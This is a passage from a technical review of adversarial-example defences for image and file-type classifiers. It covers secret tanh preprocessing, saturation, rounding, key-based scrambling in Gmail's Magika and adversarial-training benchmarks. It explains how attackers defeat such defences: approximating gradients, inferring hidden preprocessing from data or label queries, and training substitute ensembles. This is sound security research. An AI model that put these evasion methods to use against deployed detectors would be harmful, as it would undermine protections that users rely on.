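The design probably weakens averaged gradients without making them useless. The training penalises the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is smallest when they are perpendicular. If four gradients of equal length are perpendicular, a small step along their average still raises the loss for every filter, by half as much as an equal step along that filter's own gradient. The gradients would have to point in opposite directions to cancel out.

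Guesmi and Shafique checked for gradient masking and found that the gradients were neither tiny nor huge, and that they correctly predicted how the loss responds to small changes. These checks show that the gradients are accurate, but they can still lead an attack to a poor local solution. This may have happened on the ResNet, where the VMI attack, which they ran without any knowledge of the filters, left 53.4% accuracy, slightly less than the adaptive PGD attack did. AutoAttack with EOT reduced accuracy further, to 50.1%.

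The test set may also have been small. All the ResNet's results with JPEG compression are multiples of 1/189, which suggests 189 images and an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points in each figure. Guesmi and Shafique ran all of these attacks themselves. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose inventors had also run adaptive attacks on their own work. DRIFT's figures are therefore best read as upper estimates of its robust accuracy.

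## A tanh input layer kept secret from the attacker

Rounding failed against attackers who replaced its missing gradient with an approximation. In response, *Blind Pre-Processing* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2018) passed pixels through tanh before rounding them and proposed hiding this whole input stage from the attacker. It also attacked the networks that received the transformed inputs, which the tabular studies of smooth clipping did not do.

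The attacker knows the network's architecture, weights, gradients and training algorithm, and has the training data from before and after preprocessing. But they cannot inspect the preprocessing, compute gradients through it, or run new inputs through it without a key.

### The pipeline and its scores

Rakin and colleagues start from the argument that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Adding nonlinear functions inside a network tends to make it harder to train, so they put one in front of the network. Each pixel first goes through tanh. An optional smoothing step replaces each value with the largest in its 3×3 neighbourhood. Batch normalisation, also optional, subtracts the mean of the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. The pipeline then rounds each value to one of 15 levels and converts it to a thermometer code.

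Pixel values already lie in a fixed range, so tanh has no extreme values to remove. If they are scaled from 0 to 1, tanh only changes the spacing between them. Black stays at 0 and white moves to 0.76. Differences between dark shades remain almost the same, while differences between the brightest shades shrink by more than half.

The attack was LS-PGA, a gradient method for discrete inputs that was introduced with thermometer encoding. It treats each pixel as a blend of the levels within the perturbation budget, adjusts the blends by following the gradient, and then picks one level per pixel. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST, 0.047 on SVHN and 0.031 on CIFAR-10, and the attack ran for 7 to 10 steps. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

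| Data and training | Thermometer code alone | With tanh | With tanh and batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.2%, 0% | 99.56%, 69.55% | 99.2%, 98.3% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.03%, 94.02% | 99.5%, 94.42% | 99.43%, 98.65% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 96.96%, 48.02% | 96.56%, 49.39% | 84.19%, 47.86% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 97.18%, 95.02% | 96.11%, 95.06% | 59.84%, 94.55% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.42%, 43.5% | 90.36%, 46.14% | 79.67%, 15.45% |
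| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 90.18%, 83.6% | 89.52%, 86.61% | 63.71%, 77.46% |

On CIFAR-10, a network with no defence correctly classified 93.72% of clean images and 4.10% of attacked ones. Tanh followed by rounding and a thermometer code raised accuracy under attack to 46.14% and lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. The rounding and the thermometer code account for nearly all of this change on their own. Tanh added only 2.6 points under attack without adversarial training and 3.0 with it. On SVHN, it added 1.4 points without adversarial training and almost nothing with it. Every experiment with tanh also used rounding and the thermometer code, so none tests tanh by itself.

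Even these small gains are uncertain, because LS-PGA is a weak attack. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, BPDA lowered the accuracy of thermometer-encoded networks about 50 points more than LS-PGA did. A 3-point gain under LS-PGA may not hold under a stronger attack. Rakin and colleagues say they also had reasonable success against the newer BPDA attack, but give no figures.

### Tanh against sigmoid

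Without adversarial training, tanh made a large difference only on MNIST, where it raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 69.55%. A sigmoid in the same position scored 0% without adversarial training and 8% with it. This is puzzling because a sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh of half the input, and the first layer of a network can undo the shift and rescaling through its weights and biases. Between 0 and 1 both curves are smooth and rising, and the sigmoid is nearly a straight line.

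The rounding that comes next may affect tanh and the sigmoid differently. Over the pixel range, tanh runs from 0 to 0.76, while the sigmoid runs only from 0.50 to 0.73. If the 15 levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, tanh uses 12 of them and the sigmoid uses 4, so the network behind the sigmoid would receive much coarser images. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and Rakin and colleagues did not test it.

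It can't be the full explanation either, because the thermometer code without squeezing uses all 15 levels and also scored 0%. The number of levels also doesn't change the relative size of the attack much. Brightening a black pixel by 0.3 moves it 4 of the 14 steps towards white without squeezing, 4 of 11 with tanh, and 1 of 3 with the sigmoid, which is roughly a third of the way in each case. The gap between 0% and 69.55% may therefore depend on how well a seven-step search happened to work on each encoding.

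Rakin and colleagues suggest that tanh spreads pixel values further apart, so that object edges become sharper and noise matters less. Tanh alone cannot do this, because its slope never exceeds 1 and so two pixel values are never further apart after it than before. Any wider spread in their data would have to come from another rescaling step.

The small gain on CIFAR-10 may have a simpler cause. Tanh compresses the bright shades, so each rounding level covers a wider range of them. If pixel values were evenly spread, raising every pixel by 0.031 would move about 43% of them to the next level without tanh, but only about 33% with it. Rounding to fewer levels would have much the same effect.

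### Results that no defence could achieve

Rakin and colleagues present one experiment as evidence that the defence is unusually strong. When they raised the budget on MNIST from 0.1 to 0.5, the accuracy of the full method without adversarial training fell only from 98.99% to 95.52%. With adversarial training, it was still 97.88% at 0.5.

These figures show that the attack failed. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same grey. As Carlini and colleagues point out, this leaves any classifier guessing, which means about 10% accuracy on ten digits. The thermometer code with adversarial training scored 38.08% at this budget, so the attack was too weak even in that case. An attacker can submit a grey image without a gradient or any knowledge of the preprocessing, so keeping the input layer secret can't explain the result.

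Some of the results with batch normalisation are equally implausible. On SVHN, a network with adversarial training and batch normalisation but no tanh classified 45.50% of clean images correctly and 93.48% of attacked ones, so the attack more than doubled its accuracy. One possible reason is that the network learned during training to infer the correct label from the attack's changes, which are computed using that label. Another is that it adapted to batches of attacked images, whose means and standard deviations differ from those of clean batches.

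The paper also scores defences by the accuracy under attack divided by the sum of the clean and attacked accuracies. A higher ratio is meant to indicate a better defence, but the ratio also rises when clean accuracy falls. The SVHN network with 45.50% clean accuracy scores 67%, while the one with tanh scores 50% despite having higher accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack. Rakin and colleagues still chose tanh alone for SVHN, and for CIFAR-10 too, because batch normalisation reduced clean accuracy too much.

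Batch normalisation would also be awkward to use, because the prediction for one image depends on the other images in its batch, and the experiments used batches of 100. The paper suggests autonomous vehicles as an application, but a car has to react to each camera image as it arrives.

### A known tanh is one more layer

An attacker who knows that a tanh precedes the network can still compute usable gradients. By the chain rule, the tanh only multiplies each pixel's gradient by the slope of tanh at that pixel's value, which lies between 0.42 and 1 for pixels between 0 and 1. Standard software computes this automatically along with the gradients of the other layers.

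The slope is also never negative, so it cannot change the sign of a gradient. FGSM and the usual ℓ∞ form of PGD use only the sign, so at any given image they move each pixel in the same direction whether or not they account for the slope of the tanh. The attacker only has to make sure the network receives the squeezed values when computing its gradient.

Because tanh is invertible, the attacker can also search directly among the squeezed values and convert the result back with the inverse of tanh. With a budget of 0.031, for example, a pixel of 0.5 may take any value from 0.469 to 0.531, which tanh maps to the range from 0.437 to 0.486. The attacker searches within a range like this for each pixel. Every adversarial example within these ranges corresponds to exactly one permitted image, so the tanh removes none of them.

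The tanh narrows the range from 0.062 to 0.049, but it also shrinks the difference between black and white by about the same proportion, and larger weights can make up for both. When the rounding is included, the attacker keeps the tanh as it is and uses BPDA only for the rounding.

### The case for hiding the layer

Rakin and colleagues conclude from the work of Athalye and colleagues that no defence based on obstructing gradients can survive an attacker with full access, but they argue that such access is unrealistic. In their view, an attacker who could not see the input layer would have nothing to approximate, and defences that had already failed would work again.

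They propose building the layer from polymorphic logic gates, which look identical on the chip whatever operation they perform, so someone who took the chip apart could not work out the layer's function. A key would unlock the layer, so nobody without it could feed in test images and study the outputs. For a simple operation on 256 inputs, they estimate about 9 × 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many to try. The owner could also assign different keys to different preprocessing functions.

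Under the paper's own assumptions, the attacker doesn't need the key, so the number of possible keys doesn't matter. The attacker can work out what the layer does by comparing the training data before and after preprocessing. Without smoothing or batch normalisation, the layer treats each colour value separately, and an 8-bit image has only 256 possible values. The CIFAR-10 training set contains about 154 million colour values, more than enough to build a table of the layer's output for each possible value. Batch normalisation adds two unknown numbers per batch, the mean and the standard deviation, and the attacker can estimate both.

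Hiding the design also goes against Kerckhoffs' principle, which Carlini and colleagues apply even when the attacker can only send queries. They accept a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that a defender adds to a classifier's output, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

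The tanh layer does poorly on both conditions. The network was trained on one encoding, so replacing the function means retraining the network, and in a car it could mean replacing hardware too. Few substitutes are available, and the sigmoid did far worse in the paper's own test. An attacker could easily extract the function because it amounts to a table of 256 entries. Athalye and colleagues say that any compelling threat model should at least let the attacker query the system, which the locked layer is meant to prevent. But an attacker could still query a self-driving car by holding up altered signs and watching how it responds.

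### Working out a hidden transform from labels

Preprocessing unknown to the attacker can make an attack less efficient. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studies attackers who see only the predicted label and try many small variations of an image to find where it changes. If the system crops, shrinks or rounds the image first, many variations become identical, and the attacker wastes queries on them. Existing attacks needed changes up to seven times as large when the preprocessor was unknown.

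The advantage disappears once the attacker identifies the preprocessor. Against an ImageNet classifier with no preprocessing, the strongest attack needed changes with an average Euclidean length of 3.6. When the system rounded its inputs to 4 bits without the attacker's knowledge, the length rose to 9.7. An attack that accounted for the rounding needed only 3.1, less than with no rounding, probably because rounding can enlarge a small change that pushes a pixel across a threshold.

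Sitawarin and colleagues identify the preprocessor by guessing and checking. They first find two nearly identical images with different labels, so close to the boundary between classes that almost any change is likely to alter at least one label. They then change both images in a way that the guessed preprocessor would erase. The labels cannot change if the guess is right, so if they stay the same through several such tests, the guess is probably correct. On publicly hosted image classifiers, they needed about 50 queries to identify a crop or a common resizing method, 70 for the strength of JPEG compression, and 632 on average for an arbitrary resizing method.

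The method is limited against a hidden tanh because it can only recognise transforms on the attacker's list of guesses, and it relies on transforms that give different inputs the same output. Tanh alone never does this, so the attacker also wastes no queries on variations that become identical after the transform. Hiding tanh should therefore make little difference to an attack that uses only labels.

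Tanh followed by rounding merges some inputs that rounding alone would keep separate, and an attacker can test for this. Suppose the levels are again evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Brightnesses of 0.72 and 0.81 round to the same level after tanh, but to different levels without it. An attacker could change pixels from one value to the other and check whether the model's labels change. This test extends the method of Sitawarin and colleagues, who did not try tanh.

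### Hidden offsets and secret keys

Gmail uses Magika, a Google network that recognises file types, to send attachments to the right malware scanner. Google had published the network, so attackers could study a copy. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) examined how well a private version with different preprocessing would protect the service.

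Magika reads only a few stretches of each file, so one defence was to shift these stretches by secret amounts. This greatly reduced the success of attacks prepared on a single substitute network. But attackers with enough computing power could train many substitutes with different shifts and look for changes that fooled all of them, which raised the success rate above 90%. They needed less computing power if they first probed the service to narrow down the shifts. As with tanh, the defender had chosen from a small family of similar functions, and an attacker could target the whole family without knowing which function was in use.

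A secret key worked better. Nasr and colleagues developed a defence that scrambles the input in blocks of 16 bytes, using one round of the encryption standard AES, and trains the network on the scrambled data. The method is public and only the key is secret. Attackers succeeded only about 20% of the time, even when they trained 512 substitute networks with other keys and could change 50 bytes. Google has deployed this version in Gmail.

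The AES step probably succeeds where a hidden tanh would fail because it scrambles the input. Tanh keeps every pixel in place and preserves the order from dark to bright, so a substitute network without it is likely to respond to similar changes. AES mixes the bytes within each block in a way that depends on the key, so a substitute trained with a different key learns different patterns. The mixing also makes the data harder to learn from. Accuracy fell significantly with further rounds of AES, and Nasr and colleagues doubt the method would suit tasks with subtler patterns than file types.

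Researchers had already tried secret keys on images. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), the attacker knows the architecture and training data and sees the outputs, but lacks the key to a secret transform. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a public algorithm whose key the defender can replace by retraining the model. Both are less open to the objection to hidden designs than a secret tanh is. However, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defence. An attacker who obtained the key to the Gmail defence, or could send the service a very large number of queries, could also defeat it.

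## Training and testing on images pushed towards black and white

A rounding step or a hidden tanh layer transforms the image after the attacker has altered it. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) transformed the images before the attack. They pushed the pixels of a whole data set towards black and white, trained networks on the result, and let the attacker alter the transformed images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43.2% to almost 80% under the same attack budget.

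Ding and colleagues wanted to explain why adversarial training works so much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, although the best ordinary networks classify both almost equally well. Adversarial training gave 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3. It gave about half that on CIFAR-10, even though the attack could change each pixel by only 8/255, or 0.031. They looked for the cause in the pixel values, which are mostly close to black or white in MNIST but not in CIFAR-10.

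### The saturation formula

For a pixel x between 0 and 1, the transformed value is

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

Ding and colleagues call this operation saturation, meaning a change in the images rather than the flat part of a unit's curve. The formula leaves the image unchanged at p = 2. Higher values of p push pixels towards 0 or 1, lower values pull them towards mid-grey, and an infinite p makes every pixel black or white.

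| Original pixel | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = 8 | p = 16 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.5002 | 0.51 | 0.571 | 0.688 | 0.807 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.70 | 0.816 | 0.898 | 0.946 | 1 |

For example, when the pixel is 0.70 and p is 8, the value of 2x − 1 is 0.4 and the exponent is 1/4. The fourth root of 0.4 is 0.795. Halving that and adding 0.5 gives 0.898.

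### Equal clean error, unequal robust error

For any finite p, saturation is invertible. A classifier for the saturated images could undo the transform and then apply the best classifier for the originals, so the lowest achievable clean error is the same for both. The lowest achievable robust error may differ, because an invertible map can change the distance between an image and the boundary between classes.

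Ding and colleagues show how large the difference can be with data spread evenly over all possible images. Suppose an image has 3,072 colour values, as in CIFAR-10, and its label depends only on whether the first value exceeds one half. An attacker with a budget of ε can change the answer only when that value lies within ε of one half. This happens for a fraction 2ε of images, or 6.3% when ε is 8/255.

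Now suppose the label depends on whether the sum of all the values exceeds half its maximum. Both rules divide the possible images into equal halves, so an invertible map can turn the first problem into the second. The best classifier still makes no errors on clean images, but Ding and colleagues prove that its robust error is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) for images with d values, which is about 92% here. The actual error is close to 100%, because moving every value by 0.031 shifts the sum by 96, six times its standard deviation of 16.

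This is the robust error of the classifier with the best clean accuracy. A classifier that always gave the same answer would be wrong only half the time under attack, but it would be useless. The map in the example also mixes all the pixels, while saturation treats each pixel separately, so only an experiment could show whether saturation has a similar effect.

### CIFAR-10 at fourteen levels

At each saturation level, Ding and colleagues trained one network normally and another adversarially, then tested both on images saturated to the same level. They attacked the saturated images using PGD with 10 steps and a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the share of predictions, right or wrong, that the attack did not change.

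| Level p | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Unchanged predictions, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| 1.5 | 94.7% | 83.7% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| 1.75 | 95.2% | 84.9% | 41.1% | 41.5% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| 2.25 | 94.8% | 85.4% | 44.4% | 44.9% |
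| 2.5 | 94.8% | 84.8% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 99.1% |
| 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

With ordinary training, clean accuracy falls by only 2.1 points between levels 2 and 16, so the images remain about as easy to classify. Robust accuracy rises by 36.2 points over the same range. At level 16 the attack changes almost none of the predictions, so nearly all the remaining errors also occur without the attack.

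Ding and colleagues tested two explanations. The first is that pixels near 0 or 1 can change less, because the attacker must keep them in the valid range. When they let the attack leave that range, robust accuracy at level 8 stayed at 78.1%. The second is that saturation moves images of different classes further apart. They reduced the contrast of black-and-white digits until the classes were as close together as in a blurred version of MNIST. Accuracy under attack was still higher on the reduced-contrast digits, at 98.6% compared with 91.3% on the blurred ones. They concluded that neither factor explains the whole effect.

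The 8-bit format of the images may also be a factor. The two shades closest to mid-grey are 127 and 128. At level 4 they become 0.469 and 0.531, so a change of 0.031 is just enough to move either one to the middle. At level 8 they become 0.375 and 0.625, and no permitted change can move a pixel past the middle. A network that considered only whether each pixel was dark or light would then be immune to the attack. It would also ignore all other shading, which may be why the adversarially trained networks settle near 80% clean accuracy, the same as on purely black-and-white images.

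### Blurred digits, brighter photographs and outlines

The effect also works in reverse. Ding and colleagues gave MNIST digits grey edges by averaging each pixel with its neighbours and keeping the larger of the average and the original value. The robust accuracies below are for a budget of 0.3.

| MNIST version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
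|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothed, window of 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Smoothed, window of 4 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 90.3% |
| Smoothed, window of 6 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 87.6% |
| Smoothed, window of 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Even a change in exposure can affect the results of adversarial training. Gamma correction replaces each pixel x with x^γ, which brightens an image when γ is below 1 and darkens it when γ is above 1. Ding and colleagues tried values from 0.6 to 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy hardly changed under ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely under adversarial training. One reason may be that the same perturbation budget corresponds to different changes in the uncorrected image. For a pixel with an original value of 0.1, a change of 0.031 after correction matches a change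 of about 0.02 before correction at γ = 0.6 and about 0.06 at γ = 1.4.

A data set can be harder to classify but easier to defend. Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing, to black-and-white outlines. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%. With adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.2% and robust accuracy from 65.3% to 86.6%.

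### A proof for black-and-white digits

Accuracy under PGD is only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, so Ding and colleagues also trained a small network with Wong and Kolter's method, which uses linear programming to prove an upper limit on the error under any permitted change. On MNIST digits rounded to black and white, the network had 97.65% clean accuracy and a provable robust error of 3.00%. Attacks within the budget could therefore raise its error on the test images from 2.35% to at most 3.00%.

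On the original digits, the same method could prove only that the error was at most 37.70%. Much of this difference probably comes from the proof method, because PGD raised the error on the original digits to only 4.9%, although in a different network.

Black-and-white digits are easy to protect in this setting because the attacker can move a black pixel only to 0.3 and a white one only to 0.7. Two ReLU units can cancel such a change exactly:

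[max(0, x − 0.3) − max(0, x − 0.7)] / 0.4.

This function equals 0 for every input up to 0.3 and 1 for every input from 0.7 to 1. The network can build its own bounded transform because no genuine pixel lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Why saturating the input is not a defence

In all these experiments, the budget limits changes to the transformed image. Ding and colleagues say that they treat each transformed data set as new data and that their work differs from preprocessing. A real attacker would alter the original photograph before the defender's system saturated it.

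The slope of the saturation formula shows what would happen to such a change:

dx̂/dx = (2/p) · |2x − 1|^(2/p − 1).

At p = 8, the slope is one quarter for black and white pixels, but it grows without limit as x approaches one half. Saturation therefore enlarges small changes to pixels with values between about 0.42 and 0.58 and shrinks small changes to other pixels. The table shows the effect on two pixels that an attacker raises by 8/255.

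| Original pixel | After the attack | Saturated, without attack | Saturated, with attack | Change the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| 0.49 | 0.521 | 0.312 | 0.727 | 0.415 |

Saturation shrinks the change to the dark pixel to less than a third of its size, but multiplies the change to the grey one by 13. Adversarial training prepared the network for changes of at most 0.031. The gap between shades 127 and 128 protected the network in the experiments, but now it helps the attacker, because a single brightness step across it moves the saturated value by 0.25.

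The saturation curve still runs from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1. If pixel values were evenly spread, saturation would only shift the network's sensitivity from dark and light pixels to grey ones. Saturation is also invertible for any finite p, so like tanh it removes no adversarial examples. Ding and colleagues did not test attacks on the original images, so the effect on robust accuracy is unknown.

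### Where rounding does protect

Unlike saturation, rounding at one half protects most MNIST pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot alter the rounded value of any pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8, even if they know about the rounding. For example, a black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 still rounds to 0.

An attacker can still exploit the grey pixels along the edges of a digit. Raising one from 0.4 to 0.7 changes its rounded value from 0 to 1, so the network receives a change of 1 instead of 0.3. The proof of 3.00% does not cover this attack, because it assumes that no pixel changes by more than 0.3 after rounding.

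*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) calls the underlying requirement separability, meaning that pixel values must form clusters so far apart that no permitted change moves a pixel from one to another. The paper plots the roughly four million distinct pixel colours in the CIFAR-10 training set and finds no clear clusters, which is consistent with rounding's failure on natural images.

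### Adversarial training today

Saturation did not produce the high robust accuracies by itself, because all the networks behind those figures also had adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal of this training as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. For each training image, PGD first searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

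Preprocessing puts a function chosen by the designer in front of the network, whereas adversarial training changes the network's weights. Adversarial training adds nothing that blocks gradients, so standard attacks test it more fairly. Its drawback is the extra compute, since the usual 10-step attack multiplies the compute for each training step by nine, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the early network by Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. A network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images ranks first, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), by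 Wu, Song and colleagues, reports slightly higher figures for a large vision transformer, 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. That result comes from their own AutoAttack test and does not appear on the leaderboard.

The small networks that Ding and colleagues trained in 2019 scored up to 79.9% on saturated images with the same nominal budget. This does not show that saturation beats the current record, because the attacker was changing different images and 10-step PGD is weaker than AutoAttack.

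The leaderboard lists a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, for the first-placed network with MeanSparse added. MeanSparse adds functions to a trained network to suppress small variations of its internal features around their averages. An adaptive attack using BPDA lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly less than the network achieves without MeanSparse.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on which networks are compared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 99.50% for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which is 5.8 points above the first-placed network and 3.7 above Wu and colleagues' vision transformer. These gaps also reflect differences in architecture and training data. Bunzel found ordinary networks of exactly the same design for 41 robust networks, and the average loss among these was 7.9 points. On CIFAR-100, it was 14.0 points.

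The newest training methods have lost less clean accuracy. A network in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reached 93.17% clean and 67.86% robust accuracy. RobustBench lists an ordinary network of the same design at 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy. The new method improved robust accuracy by only about half a percentage point over its predecessor.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the networks and data sets become. This is partly because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In a small study with human participants, they estimated that this was true of about 10% of the attacked images, so even a network that judged images as people do would be marked wrong on them.
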